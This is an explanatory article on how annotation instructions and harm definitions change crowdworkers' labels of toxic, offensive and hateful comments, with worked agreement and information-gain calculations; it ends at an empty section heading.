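# How annotation instructions and harm definitions change crowdworkers' labels of toxic and offensive comments

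## How comments are labelled and what the instructions contain

Toxic comment annotation means reading online comments and marking those that are toxic, offensive or hateful. The labelled comments form datasets used to train classifiers, which are programs that recognise harmful comments automatically. Crowdworkers do much of this labelling as short paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Their written instructions vary considerably between datasets, both in what they call the harm and in how precisely they define it.

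Nobody can look up whether a comment is toxic, so *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats annotation as a form of measurement, in which a team defines a concept, builds an instrument to detect it, applies the instrument and checks the quality of the results. The harm concept is the property that annotators look for, such as hatefulness or toxicity. The annotation instrument is everything an annotator sees and answers, including the concept's name and definition, the examples, questions and response options, and the layout and order of the screens.

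### One comment's path

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, drew 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million news comments from a commenting platform that has since closed. One of the comments was "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Two thirds of the sample mentioned either African American or LGBTQ people, and no more than 30% of the comments could score above 0.6 on Perspective, a public tool that rates text for toxicity. This cap limited how much abuse the raters had to read, but it also meant that Perspective's scores partly determined how much toxicity was in the sample before anyone labelled it.

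Other teams instead try to collect plenty of hate speech. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) looked for hate speech about refugees by searching Twitter for ten hashtags that could easily be used in insults. They collected 13,766 tweets and filtered them down to 541.

A contractor recruited English speakers in the United States, aged 18 to 35, as raters for Goyal and colleagues. Candidates took a screening test built from 50 questions, saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and had to maintain at least 75% accuracy. The test trained raters as much as it selected them, since anyone who passed had already learned something about how the requesters read a comment. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the groups under study out of the test because they did not want to teach a "correct" answer to those examples.

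Five raters from the study's control pool then judged the sentence about the gay family members, and four of them marked it toxic or very toxic. (In a pool of raters who identify as LGBTQ, none of the five did.)

Researchers then turn the raters' answers into training data for a classifier, usually by majority vote, which here gives the comment the label "toxic". Harvey and colleagues note that annotation teams often treat this result as a "silver label", a stand-in for a truth they do not have. The vote discards information about disagreement, so a comment that splits five raters three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agree. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025), who re-annotated 1,983 posts from an older toxicity dataset, concluded that five labels per comment are enough to show meaningful patterns of disagreement and to help tell real disagreement from error. Some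 teams skip the vote. Goyal and colleagues trained their classifiers on the fraction of raters who had marked a comment toxic, 0.8 in this case, and Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, trained theirs on all three separate labels for each tweet.

Developers also use the labels to evaluate the trained classifier. They hold back part of the dataset and score the classifier by how well it reproduces the labels there. If the training and test labels come from the same instrument, a classifier can get a high score by learning that instrument's peculiarities, and developers can't tell from the score that this has happened.

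### What the annotator reads and answers

Goyal and colleagues reproduce their full rating template, which follows one that earlier toxicity projects used. The template is about one page long, and nearly every part of it leaves something for raters to interpret.

| Part of the instrument | What the template contains | What the annotator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Way out | A checkbox for comments in a foreign language or otherwise incomprehensible, with "different dialect" among the reasons | Whether unfamiliar English is unreadable or only unfamiliar |
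| Concept names | Toxicity, plus profanity, insult, threat and identity-based negativity | How much the everyday sense of the word counts beside the definition |
| Definition of "toxic" | Rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave or stop sharing their views | Which user to imagine, and how likely "somewhat likely" is |
| Response options | Very toxic, toxic, not sure, not toxic; for the other concepts yes, no or not sure | Where one level stops and the next begins |
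| Rule for doubt | On the insult question only: lean towards "yes" or "not sure" | How much doubt is enough to invoke it |
| Worked examples | Short comments with the answers filled in, among them a plain insult and an enthusiastic thank-you with a swear word in it | How far the examples carry over to longer or more indirect comments |
| Order | Profanity, insult, threat and identity first, toxicity last | Whether a "yes" further up commits them to "toxic" at the end |

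The article contains two versions of the definition of toxicity. In the methods section, toxic comments are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that would probably cause people to quit a discussion. Read strictly, this requires both rudeness and a tendency to drive people away. The raters' template joins the two parts with "or otherwise", so either one looks sufficient. A polite remark that makes gay readers want to leave would therefore count as toxic under the template but not under the strict reading. Anyone who reuses the dataset after reading only the methods section will have a slightly wrong idea of what the raters were asked.

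Choices made after the labelling also matter. In the template, "I'm not sure" is the answer for a comment that might be toxic depending on the context, which seems to fit the sentence about the gay family members. But when the researchers computed the fraction for training, they counted only the two toxic levels, so an unsure rater had the same effect as one who found the comment not toxic.

This template has definitions and examples but no long, detailed guidelines with rulings on borderline cases. Kern and colleagues gave their annotators a similar level of detail in a tutorial with definitions and sample tweets. The annotators could reopen the definitions at any time.

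Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, review research on crowdwork and report that workers tend to see the requester as better informed, and so try to judge ambiguous items as the requester would. Workers also have a financial reason to do this, since requesters on some platforms can reject work and withhold pay. In one survey cited there, 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it. When instructions are unclear, labels may therefore reflect guesses about what the requester wants rather than workers' own opinions, and a small hint in the wording can influence labels more than its writer intended.

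### Prevalence and agreement

Prevalence, one of two numbers that summarise most labelled datasets, is the share of comments labelled with the harm concept. It depends on the sampling, as the hashtag search and the 30% cap show, on the instrument, and on how annotators' votes are combined. If one of three annotators labels a comment harmful, the comment counts as harmless under a majority rule but harmful under a rule that requires only one vote. Kern and colleagues report the share of individual labels, not the share of majority labels.

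The other number concerns agreement. Raw agreement, the percentage of comments on which two annotators give the same answer, flatters everyone when harmful comments are rare, because two people who hardly ever say yes will match most of the time whatever they are reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two annotators would reach if each kept their own rate of yes and no answers but assigned them to comments at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

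Suppose two annotators label 100 comments. Both mark the same 5 as harmful and pass the same 75, and each marks 10 that the other passes. Their raw agreement is 80%. Each has marked 15 comments, so by chance alone they would agree on a "yes" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and on a "no" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, or 74.5% in total. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. The low figure reflects how rarely they agreed on which comments were harmful, since both marked only 5 of the 25 comments that at least one of them marked.

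If half the comments are harmful, the two annotators might both mark 40 as harmful, both pass 40 and still disagree on 20. Raw agreement stays at 80%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction but is calculated from disagreement, and it can be used with any number of annotators and with graded scales as well as yes-or-no answers. For the 100 comments with 15% marked, it also comes to 0.22. The usual thresholds are Krippendorff's own, at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. Agreement in hate speech annotation often falls far short of these. The 56 participants whom Ross and colleagues recruited online reached between 0.18 and 0.29 on 20 tweets, depending on the question and on whether they had a definition. The researchers, who knew the literature, reached 0.38 on their 541 tweets.

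The meaning of a low alpha is less clear. Alpha comes from content analysis, where coders are supposed to be interchangeable and any personal leaning counts as a fault. Díaz and colleagues reject that premise for subjective tasks, since people with different lives can have good reasons to read a comment differently. A high alpha can also mislead, because annotators can agree on the wrong label, as Harvey and colleagues stress, for instance when they all misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If a template told people to mark every comment with a swear word as toxic, agreement would be very high, but the enthusiastic thank-you would be wrongly labelled toxic.

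### Three things that new instructions can change

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing circumstances such as tiredness or distraction. They include no separate term for the wording of the instructions. Researchers could not estimate one from an ordinary dataset, because all the annotators get the same instructions. To measure the effect of wording, they need an experiment in which annotators label the same comments under two or more versions of the instructions.

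Changing the instructions can have three separate effects. It can change how many comments annotators mark, which ones they mark, or how much they agree. In an invented example, three annotators label the same ten comments, numbered from mildest (1) to worst (10), under four versions of the instructions.

| Version | Majority marks as harmful | Prevalence | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
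| Broader definition | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 70% | 1.00 |
| Different concept | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Vaguer wording | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 0.48 |

Under the broader definition, comments 4 and 5 join the harmful group and none leave it. The annotators still rank the comments as before. This is a threshold shift, a change in how many comments count as harmful that leaves their order from mildest to worst largely intact. With the different concept (say, swearing instead of attacks on a group), the count stays at five, but comments 2 and 4 replace 7 and 9, so prevalence alone doesn't show the change. The vaguer wording changes no majority label, but one of the three annotators now disagrees on each of comments 4 to 7, and alpha drops by half.

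If two datasets differ only in how severe a comment must be to get a label, a developer can largely reconcile them by moving a classifier's cut-off. This won't work if one dataset labels swearing and the other labels attacks on groups.

Real changes in wording are seldom this simple, and the measures affect one another. In the example with 100 comments, kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.60 while raw agreement stayed at 80%, only because harmful comments had become more common. So when a new definition raises both prevalence and kappa, the annotators may not understand each other any better than before.

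### Where the question comes from

Survey researchers studied the effects of wording before annotation researchers did. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of an American sample answered whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% said no to allowing the speeches but only 46% said yes to forbidding them, although the two answers are logically the same. The pollster Kathy Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, gives 75% and 54%, most likely because her figures leave out people with no opinion.

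Klein and colleagues repeated the 1941 experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in total. One sample consisted of 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, the same kind of workforce that labels comments. The difference was statistically significant in 97% of the samples and much larger than in the original, with a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.96 compared with 0.65.

Some wording effects are less dependable. Frankovic cites a 1989 American survey about a speech by an admitted communist, in which 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it, so the wording made essentially no difference. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, compared asking whether someone should be "allowed" to speak against religion with asking whether they should be "allowed the freedom" to do so. In the United States in 1974, the extra words had raised approval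 from 65.8% to 71.7%. In the new experiments, they made a difference in five of eleven countries, those where people particularly value freedom. A wording effect found in one population may therefore not appear in another, which matters when nearly all the annotators in a study live in one country.

Researchers have also argued over what the forbid/allow effect is. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the two verbs lead people to form different attitudes, or whether people hold the same attitude but translate it differently into a yes or a no. The same question applies to every annotation experiment. An annotator who marks more comments under a new definition may see them differently, or may see them as before but apply a lower threshold for marking them.

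Kern and colleagues brought this tradition to machine learning and coined the term "annotation sensitivity" for the influence of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained with them. They had reason to expect a strong influence, since survey researchers have found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, and judging whether a tweet is hateful is closer to giving an opinion. However, Rugg's respondents answered once, about a principle, with nothing to consult, while Kern and colleagues' annotators each judged up to 50 actual tweets and could open a definition with a click. Those conditions could have made the annotators less sensitive to wording, or could have let the wording influence every judgment in the same way.

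## Asking for hateful, offensive or toxic comments

In *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations* (2023), Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues observed that researchers often treat "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" as interchangeable when choosing which harm to ask about and define. The team had built a University of Michigan dataset in which everyone who annotated a comment judged it for all three concepts. Differences between the three labels must therefore come from the question or from chance, because the comments and annotators are the same.

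### Three definitions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, reprint the definitions that the annotators saw ("HOT" stands for the three concepts):

- A hateful comment "expresses hatred towards a targeted group", or its author means to demean, humiliate or insult the group's members. Thomas Davidson and three co-authors wrote this definition in 2017 for a collection of tweets.
- An offensive comment "contains hurtful, derogatory, or obscene comments". This is a shortened version of a definition that Michael Wiegand and two co-authors published in 2018.
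- A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make readers want to leave a discussion". The definition comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective.

Hatefulness depends on the target, offensiveness on the content, and toxicity on the likely effect on a discussion. "The mayor is a damn fool" is offensive because it is derogatory, but it isn't hateful because it insults one person rather than a group. Whether annotators consider it toxic depends on how easily they think people leave a discussion.

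Small differences in the wording of these definitions also change what annotators are asked to judge. Wiegand's original definition covered comments "made by one person to another person". The Michigan team dropped that condition, so an obscene remark about a television network can now count as offensive. Some versions of Jigsaw's definition use "you" in place of "readers", so annotators report their own reaction instead of guessing other people's. Davidson's definition mentions a targeted group but doesn't limit it to groups defined by race, religion or similar traits. In comments about politics, the group could therefore be Republicans, police officers or people who refuse vaccines.

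The definitions mention things that annotators can't observe. *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same data, sorts the parts of each definition into features of the comment, its author and its audience. The annotators saw only the comment, so they had to guess whether the author intended to humiliate anyone and whether readers would want to leave the discussion. The term "obscene" describes the comment itself, but annotators weren't given a definition of it.

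### What 608 annotators marked

The 3,481 comments responded to political news posts and videos in August 2021 and came from Reddit (1,162), Twitter (1,154) and YouTube (1,165). Because harmful comments are rare, the team used three existing classifiers, one for each concept, to choose a sample in which about half the comments were predicted to be harmful.

The team recruited Mechanical Turk annotators who lived in the United States and had completed at least 1,000 tasks, with at least 98% of their work accepted. The annotators read the definitions and then labelled three test comments. Only people whose answers all matched the three classifiers' labels, which the researchers had checked, could continue. This screening was light, but it favoured people who read the terms roughly as the classifiers' developers had.

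The resulting pool had 608 workers, who could each label up to 100 comments. Five workers judged each comment, answering true or false for each concept. They were asked whether they perceived the comment as fitting the definition, which left room for personal judgment. A comment received a label if at least three of the five answered true. The table combines Li and colleagues' counts with sample comments from the 2025 study.

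| Majority labels | Comments | Share | One of the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,381 | 68.4% | |
| Hateful only | 57 | 1.6% | A joke about getting "anti-vaxxers" bitten by vipers |
| Offensive only | 196 | 5.6% | A question about how CNN staff can "stomach this horse crap" |
| Toxic only | 141 | 4.1% | A plea to Canadians to vote out a "lying" leader |
| Hateful and offensive | 44 | 1.3% | A claim that cities run by "the Dims" are cesspools |
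| Hateful and toxic | 40 | 1.1% | A complaint that Republicans blame migrants and then Black people |
| Offensive and toxic | 359 | 10.3% | A description of a fetus as a parasite |
| All three | 263 | 7.6% | A remark that police officers at the Capitol need a "kill switch" |

Suppose a researcher wants to report how many of these comments are harmful. If any one label is enough, the answer is 1,100 comments, or 31.6%. If a comment needs all three, it is 263, or 7.6%. The first figure is four times the second, with the same comments, the same annotators and the same votes. Using a single label gives 24.8% for offensive, 23.1% for toxic and 11.6% for hateful. (None of these figures describes political comments in general, because the team deliberately collected more harmful ones than it would have found by chance.)

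Offensive and toxic comments are almost equally common, but this does not make the two labels interchangeable. Of the 1,043 comments with at least one of these labels, 622 have both, 181 are toxic but not offensive, and 240 are offensive but not toxic. Thus 40% have only one of the two labels.

About a quarter of the 404 hateful comments are not offensive, about a quarter are not toxic, and 57 are neither. The three words therefore differ in more than how strict they are on one scale of badness. If strictness were the only difference, every hateful comment would also be offensive and toxic. The viper joke shows how a comment can be hateful but neither offensive nor toxic. It wishes harm on a group, but it contains no obscenity, and many readers would have stayed and enjoyed it.

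Some of the mismatch must be noise, though. If a comment gets three votes for "offensive" and two for "toxic", a single wavering annotator is enough to make it count as offensive but not toxic. Krippendorff's alpha stayed below 0.5 for all three concepts, so close votes were probably common. Only a second round with the same question would show how many of the 421 comments with just one of the two labels would have changed labels anyway.

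### How much one label reveals about another

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compared the concepts "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" using Venn diagrams, content analysis and a measure called information gain. They concluded that annotators do not use the three words interchangeably, and that features of the definitions and the annotators' characteristics explain much of the difference.

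Information gain is the amount by which knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no label is its entropy, in bits:

entropy(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of comments with the label. Entropy is 1 bit when half the comments have it, as with a coin toss, and 0 when all or none do. The information that "offensive" provides about "toxic" is then:

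gain = entropy of "toxic" − average entropy of "toxic" once "offensive" is known

The average covers the offensive comments and the remaining comments, weighted by their numbers. Li and colleagues' counts are enough to work it out:

1. Of all 3,481 comments, 23.1% are toxic, which gives an entropy of 0.779 bits.
2. Of the 862 offensive comments, 72.2% are toxic (0.853 bits).
3. Of the 2,619 other comments, 6.9% are toxic (0.363 bits).
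4. The weighted average of the last two entropies is 0.484 bits, so the gain is 0.779 − 0.484 = 0.295 bits.

Knowing whether a comment is offensive thus removes about 38% of the uncertainty over whether it is toxic, while knowing whether it is hateful removes only 15% (0.119 bits).

A strict label can't fully predict a looser one even when both measure the same thing, so a low gain doesn't by itself mean that the concepts differ in kind. A fairer baseline is the gain if the labels differed only in threshold, so that every comment with the stricter label also had the looser one. If every toxic comment were also offensive, with the totals unchanged, the gain would be 0.690 bits instead of 0.295. If every hateful comment were also toxic, it would be 0.287 instead of 0.119. In both cases the real labels provide a little over 40% of the baseline gain. The shortfall includes both noise and differences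 in meaning, which information gain doesn't separate.

### What the annotators reacted to

The overlap between labels does not show what annotators were looking for when they chose one label over another. For the 2025 study, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues read 909 of the comments and recorded features such as tone, sarcasm, pronouns, whom the comment addressed, and whether it contained insults, name-calling, accusations or threats. They then used regression to identify which features were associated with each majority label in the 823 comments that had a specific target.

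Insults and name-calling were associated with all three labels. An aggressive tone made the offensive label more likely, threats were associated with both the hateful and toxic labels, and sarcasm was associated only with the toxic label. None of the three definitions mentions sarcasm or threats. The researchers suggest that annotators may have taken them as signs that readers would leave. This is plausible, but nobody asked the annotators how they had interpreted the wording about leaving.

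If annotators followed the definition of hateful, they should have applied that label more often to comments aimed at groups. The researchers report that they did, but the evidence is weak. The regression combines groups and individuals in one category, so it can't isolate the distinction on which the definition depends. That category's association with the hateful label is significant only at the 10% level, and the category predicts the toxic label more clearly, even though the definition of toxic doesn't mention a target. It is quite possible that many annotators ignored the group criterion and labeled comments hateful whenever they seemed nasty enough.

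The sizes of these associations are best ignored. The article reports them as odds ratios, but several of its models have positive log-likelihoods, which a logistic regression of yes-or-no labels can't produce. These models look like ordinary linear models with transformed coefficients, which can still indicate the direction of an effect.

For the same reason, the study's main claim that the "rater effect" appeared to be the strongest predictor of every label needs some care. The rater effect is how often a comment's five annotators used that label across all their work. A one-unit increase means going from annotators who never use the label to annotators who always do, while a one-unit increase in sarcasm means only that the comment is sarcastic. A large coefficient for the rater effect therefore doesn't mean that annotators matter more than content, though it confirms that some annotators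 apply labels much more often than others under the same definition.

The researchers had also expected better agreement on hateful and offensive than on toxic, because the first two definitions refer to something in the comment itself. Agreement was highest for offensive and lowest for toxic, but the confidence intervals overlap. These results are consistent with the idea that definitions referring to visible features help annotators agree, but do not establish it.

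### The same words in other datasets

The Michigan annotators all had the same three definitions, but anyone who combines published datasets has to deal with datasets that define the same word differently or use different words for what may be the same concept.

*Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions from 23 papers in computer science and the social sciences. One paper defines "offensive" as an attack on a single individual that violates norms of politeness, while another includes any unacceptable language, even swearing that targets nobody. Several papers use Jigsaw's definition of "toxic", which depends on whether a comment would make people leave the discussion. A 2021 German shared task, in which research teams competed on one dataset, equated toxicity with uncivil communication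 and gave examples that include sarcasm, accusations of lying and text in capital letters. Under its guidelines, an angry but polite complaint typed in capitals could be labeled toxic even if it would not make anyone leave.

The papers also differ in how they relate the concepts. Some treat toxicity as a kind of offensive speech, and others do the reverse. Both can be true only if the two concepts are identical. The Michigan annotators followed neither scheme, since they gave hundreds of comments one label without the other. Pachinger and colleagues inferred some of these relations from passing remarks, without a systematic review, so their comparison can't show how common each usage is. Still, a researcher planning to merge two datasets only needs to know that these contradictions exist.

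Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, examined six English datasets, ranging from 4,000 to almost 160,000 messages. Several have a category for hate speech, but the instructions behind it differ:

- A 2016 Twitter dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy has eleven criteria for hate speech, beginning with the use of a sexist or racial slur.
- Davidson's dataset deliberately leaves out some uses of slurs, on the grounds that people often use such words in a different way.
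- HatEval, a 2019 dataset about immigrants and women, has a long list that includes portraying an ethnic group as competitors for government resources.
- Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments has a label called "identity hate", for which Fortuna and colleagues found no definition in the published instructions.

A slur that two friends jokingly use to greet each other would meet Waseem and Hovy's first criterion, but may well not count as hateful under Davidson's definition. "They come here and get all the council housing" fits HatEval's list almost word for word, but under Davidson's definition it is hateful only if the annotator thinks it expresses hatred or is intended to insult. HatEval covers only hate against immigrants and women, so it excludes the viper joke from the Michigan data, which is about people who refuse vaccines.

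To compare the datasets, Fortuna and colleagues had to give their categories common names. They merged Davidson's hateful and offensive tweets into one category and called it "toxicity", the name that Jigsaw's data already used. The choice is defensible, and they explain it, but the Michigan counts suggest that some of the merged tweets would not be toxic by Jigsaw's definition, since 28% of the offensive comments in the Michigan data were not.

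Fortuna and colleagues then represented each message as a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar vocabulary. They averaged the vectors in each category and measured the distances between categories. They also ran the datasets through Perspective, whose performance varied with both the category and the dataset. They concluded that most of the public datasets are incompatible because researchers use many different definitions for equivalent concepts. Reading the definitions shows that they do differ, but the two experiments are less direct evidence because the messages differ too. Wikipedia editors, Facebook users and people who tweet slurs write about different things, so the categories would be somewhat apart even if every team had used identical instructions.

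They found inconsistencies within one dataset too. Jigsaw's Wikipedia labels treat obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate as types of toxicity, yet 317 obscene comments, 301 insults, 54 cases of identity hate and 22 threats are not labelled toxic. An obscene comment without the toxic label isn't necessarily an error, since people also swear when they are pleased. The threats without that label are harder to explain, though close votes on separate questions might account for them.

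Fortuna and colleagues urge researchers to standardise by using existing categories where they can, and to justify and define any new ones. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), who reviewed how teams build hate speech datasets, argue that these decisions involve value judgments, which researchers should acknowledge openly. The two recommendations are compatible, but a shared vocabulary would not settle what each term covers. Researchers could agree to use "hate speech" for attacks on groups and still disagree about whether a political party is the kind of group they mean.

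### Using a toxicity score to study hate speech

Many researchers run comments through an existing classifier, such as Perspective, instead of collecting labels themselves. More than 750 research publications had used or discussed Perspective by July 2024, according to Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues' 2025 study. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but those publications will remain in the literature, and other toxicity classifiers raise the same problem.

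A classifier that reproduced the Michigan majority label for "toxic" without error would still be a poor way to count hateful comments. It would flag 803 comments, of which 303 are hateful and 500 are not, and miss another 101 hateful comments. A researcher using it would report a hate speech rate of 23.1%, when the annotators' own rate was 11.6%. A higher cut-off on a graded score could remove some of the 500 false alarms, but it could not recover any of the 101 missed comments. Better training wouldn't help either, because the classifier already reproduces the "toxic" labels perfectly.

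Perspective's separate score for identity attacks is a better starting point for this purpose than its toxicity score. The template that Goyal and colleagues gave their raters has a similar item, identity-based negativity, which covers negative, discriminatory or hateful comments about a group based on characteristics such as race, religion or gender. This item is much closer to hate speech than toxicity is, although a comment can be "negative" about a group without expressing hatred.

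A toxicity classifier may not detect what its definition describes. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which tweets that Perspective rated toxic drew more replies and longer reply chains than other tweets. They take this as a sign that annotators paid little attention to the part of the definition about leaving a discussion. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the reply counts don't prove it, because a toxic tweet can start a long quarrel among a few people while many others leave without replying.

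Combined measures have a similar problem. The University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility (CSMR) publishes the *H|O|T Speech Metric*, a running estimate of the percentage of comments on major news stories that people would label hateful, offensive or toxic. The center calculates it by converting Perspective scores with a curve fitted to human labels. This is a sensible way to correct an overall percentage, but the result doesn't distinguish the three concepts. CSMR found no significant rise on Twitter in the months after Elon Musk bought the platform in October 2022, despite sporadic reports of more hate speech there. The finding and the reports could both be correct. If 100 of the offensive comments in the Michigan data had also been hateful, the number of hateful comments would have risen by a quarter, but the share with at least one of the three labels would have stayed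 the same.

The 2023 study recommends choosing a harm concept that suits the research question and, if the only available classifier is for a different concept, stating how that affects the findings. The 2025 study turns this advice into a decision tree. Researchers check whether the classifier's definition describes features of comments, whether it matches the concept they want to study, whether the annotators saw it, and whether they had guidance on its vaguer terms. Davidson's classifier for offensive language fails the third check, because its annotators had a definition of hate speech but none of "offensive". The tree is untested, as its designers acknowledge, and using it does not replace labelling a few hundred comments from one's own data and comparing the results.

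### When the same people answer all three questions

In the Michigan data, the same five people answered all three questions about a comment, so differences between the hateful, offensive and toxic labels don't reflect differences between annotators. But people may interpret a word differently when they see it beside two similar ones. Annotators could reasonably assume that the researchers want three distinct judgments and look for reasons to answer differently, which would make the concepts seem further apart than they are in ordinary use. Annotators in a hurry might instead repeat their first answer, which would increase the overlap. We can't tell from the published counts which of these tendencies was stronger. The order of the questions can also matter.

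Davidson's team made annotators choose between hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. Only about 5% of the tweets with offensive language were labeled hate speech. In the Michigan data, where a comment could have both labels, 36% of the offensive comments were also hateful. The two samples are too different to compare directly, but Davidson's response options made any overlap impossible. A forced choice also makes the labels depend heavily on where annotators draw the line between the terms. Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, whose annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. They found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between hateful and offensive, which fits annotators having different ideas of where hate begins.

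A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each annotator just one of the words, so that nobody could compare them, and would vary the definitions separately from the words. In the Michigan data, "toxic" always came with Jigsaw's definition and "hateful" with Davidson's, so we can't tell from the labels whether annotators were responding to the definition or to what the word already meant to them. There is only weak evidence that they applied the group criterion, and sarcasm and threats influenced their labels. Together, these findings suggest that the everyday meanings of the words affected the labels considerably.

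## Showing a definition and changing what it says

Ross and colleagues asked all their participants about hate speech but showed a definition to only some of them. This is one way to separate the effect of a definition from the effect of the word it defines.

### Twitter's rule above every tweet

In one study, 56 people each took one of two online surveys, assigned at random. In the first survey, 25 people saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. In the second, 31 saw no definition and answered from personal opinion. Everyone read the same 20 German tweets in random order and judged whether each was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

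| Question | With definition | Without definition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (yes) | 32.6% | 40.3% | .26 |
| Ban (yes) | 32.6% | 17.6% | .01 |
| Offensiveness (mean) | 3.49 | 3.42 | .55 |

Only the answers about banning differ clearly, probably because of how the definition is worded. It is a rule for users that begins "You may not", so Twitter forbids any tweet that fits it. People who saw the definition gave different answers to the first two questions in 18 of 500 cases, or 3.6%. Without the definition, the two answers must have differed in at least 22.7% of cases, because that is the gap between the two percentages. Many people in that group evidently thought a tweet could be hate speech and still stay online.

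Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. But the survey doesn't rule out that participants kept their opinion and took the second question to be about the definition they had just read.

Participants who saw the definition called a smaller share of tweets hate speech, as one would expect. Twitter's rule covers direct attacks, threats and promoting violence. "The refugees will live off our money", which the researchers use to show how unclear the boundary is, does not obviously do any of these things. The rule also lists the grounds on which an attack counts, including race, national origin and religious affiliation, but refugee status is not on the list. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) breaks such definitions into components and has a separate category for citizenship and legal status, which includes immigration. A participant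 who read Twitter's rule literally could have decided that tweets attacking people only for being refugees were not hate speech.

### Did the definition change the order of the tweets?

For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the percentage of each group that called it hate speech. The two sets of percentages had a correlation of .895, so the tweets ranked in a similar order for both groups. If the definition had made people look for threats and ignore insults, threatening tweets should have moved up the order and insulting ones down. Lower percentages with a similar order fit a shift in people's threshold for calling a tweet hate speech.

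The correlation is high even though individual answers were unreliable. Alpha was between .18 and .29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Averages over many people are steadier than single answers, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate of how much steadier:

reliability of an average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of people and r is the reliability of one person's answers. If r is 0.25, the average of 25 people has a reliability of 0.89 and the average of 31 people has 0.91. Two groups of these sizes with identical instructions would then correlate at about √(0.89 × 0.91) = 0.90. The lowest and highest alphas give 0.86 and 0.92. These figures are rough because differences in leniency also affect alpha but don't affect the correlation. Still, the observed correlation of .895 is about what one would expect if the definition had not changed the order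 of the tweets. With only 20 tweets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .75 to .96, so some reordering remains possible.

The evidence for a threshold shift is incomplete, however, because the clear change in percentage was for banning, while the correlation was for hate speech. Ross and colleagues don't report how closely the two groups' orderings of the tweets matched for banning. The nearly identical offensiveness ratings give some further support for a threshold shift, because they suggest that people saw the tweets in much the same way but differed on whether to ban them. Holleman raised the same possibility about "forbid" and "allow".

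The study was too small to establish whether the definition changed how often people applied the hate speech label (p = .26). It produced 1,120 answers to each question, but the test compares 25 people's individual percentages with 31 other people's, and those percentages varied widely. The p value implies a standard error of about 7 points for the 7.7-point drop, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 21 points to a rise of about 6. A true drop of 7.7 points would matter in practice because it would remove almost a fifth of the hate speech labels, but a study would need roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

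A definition may also affect some readers more than others. In *Measuring Hate*, Hawdon, Reichelmann and colleagues (2023) showed the European Union's definition of hate speech to half of a sample of Americans aged 18 to 25, then asked everyone how much online hate they had seen or produced. The definition changed the answers, and its effect depended on the respondent's race. Respondents were reporting their own experience rather than labeling comments, so the result is only a reason to check for such differences in annotation.

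Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions. Twitter's definition was only two sentences long. Because a short definition is much less detailed than full guidelines, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) includes a control group that received only a short definition. More detailed instructions may explain the same idea at greater length, or they may change what annotators look for.

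### The same length with different content

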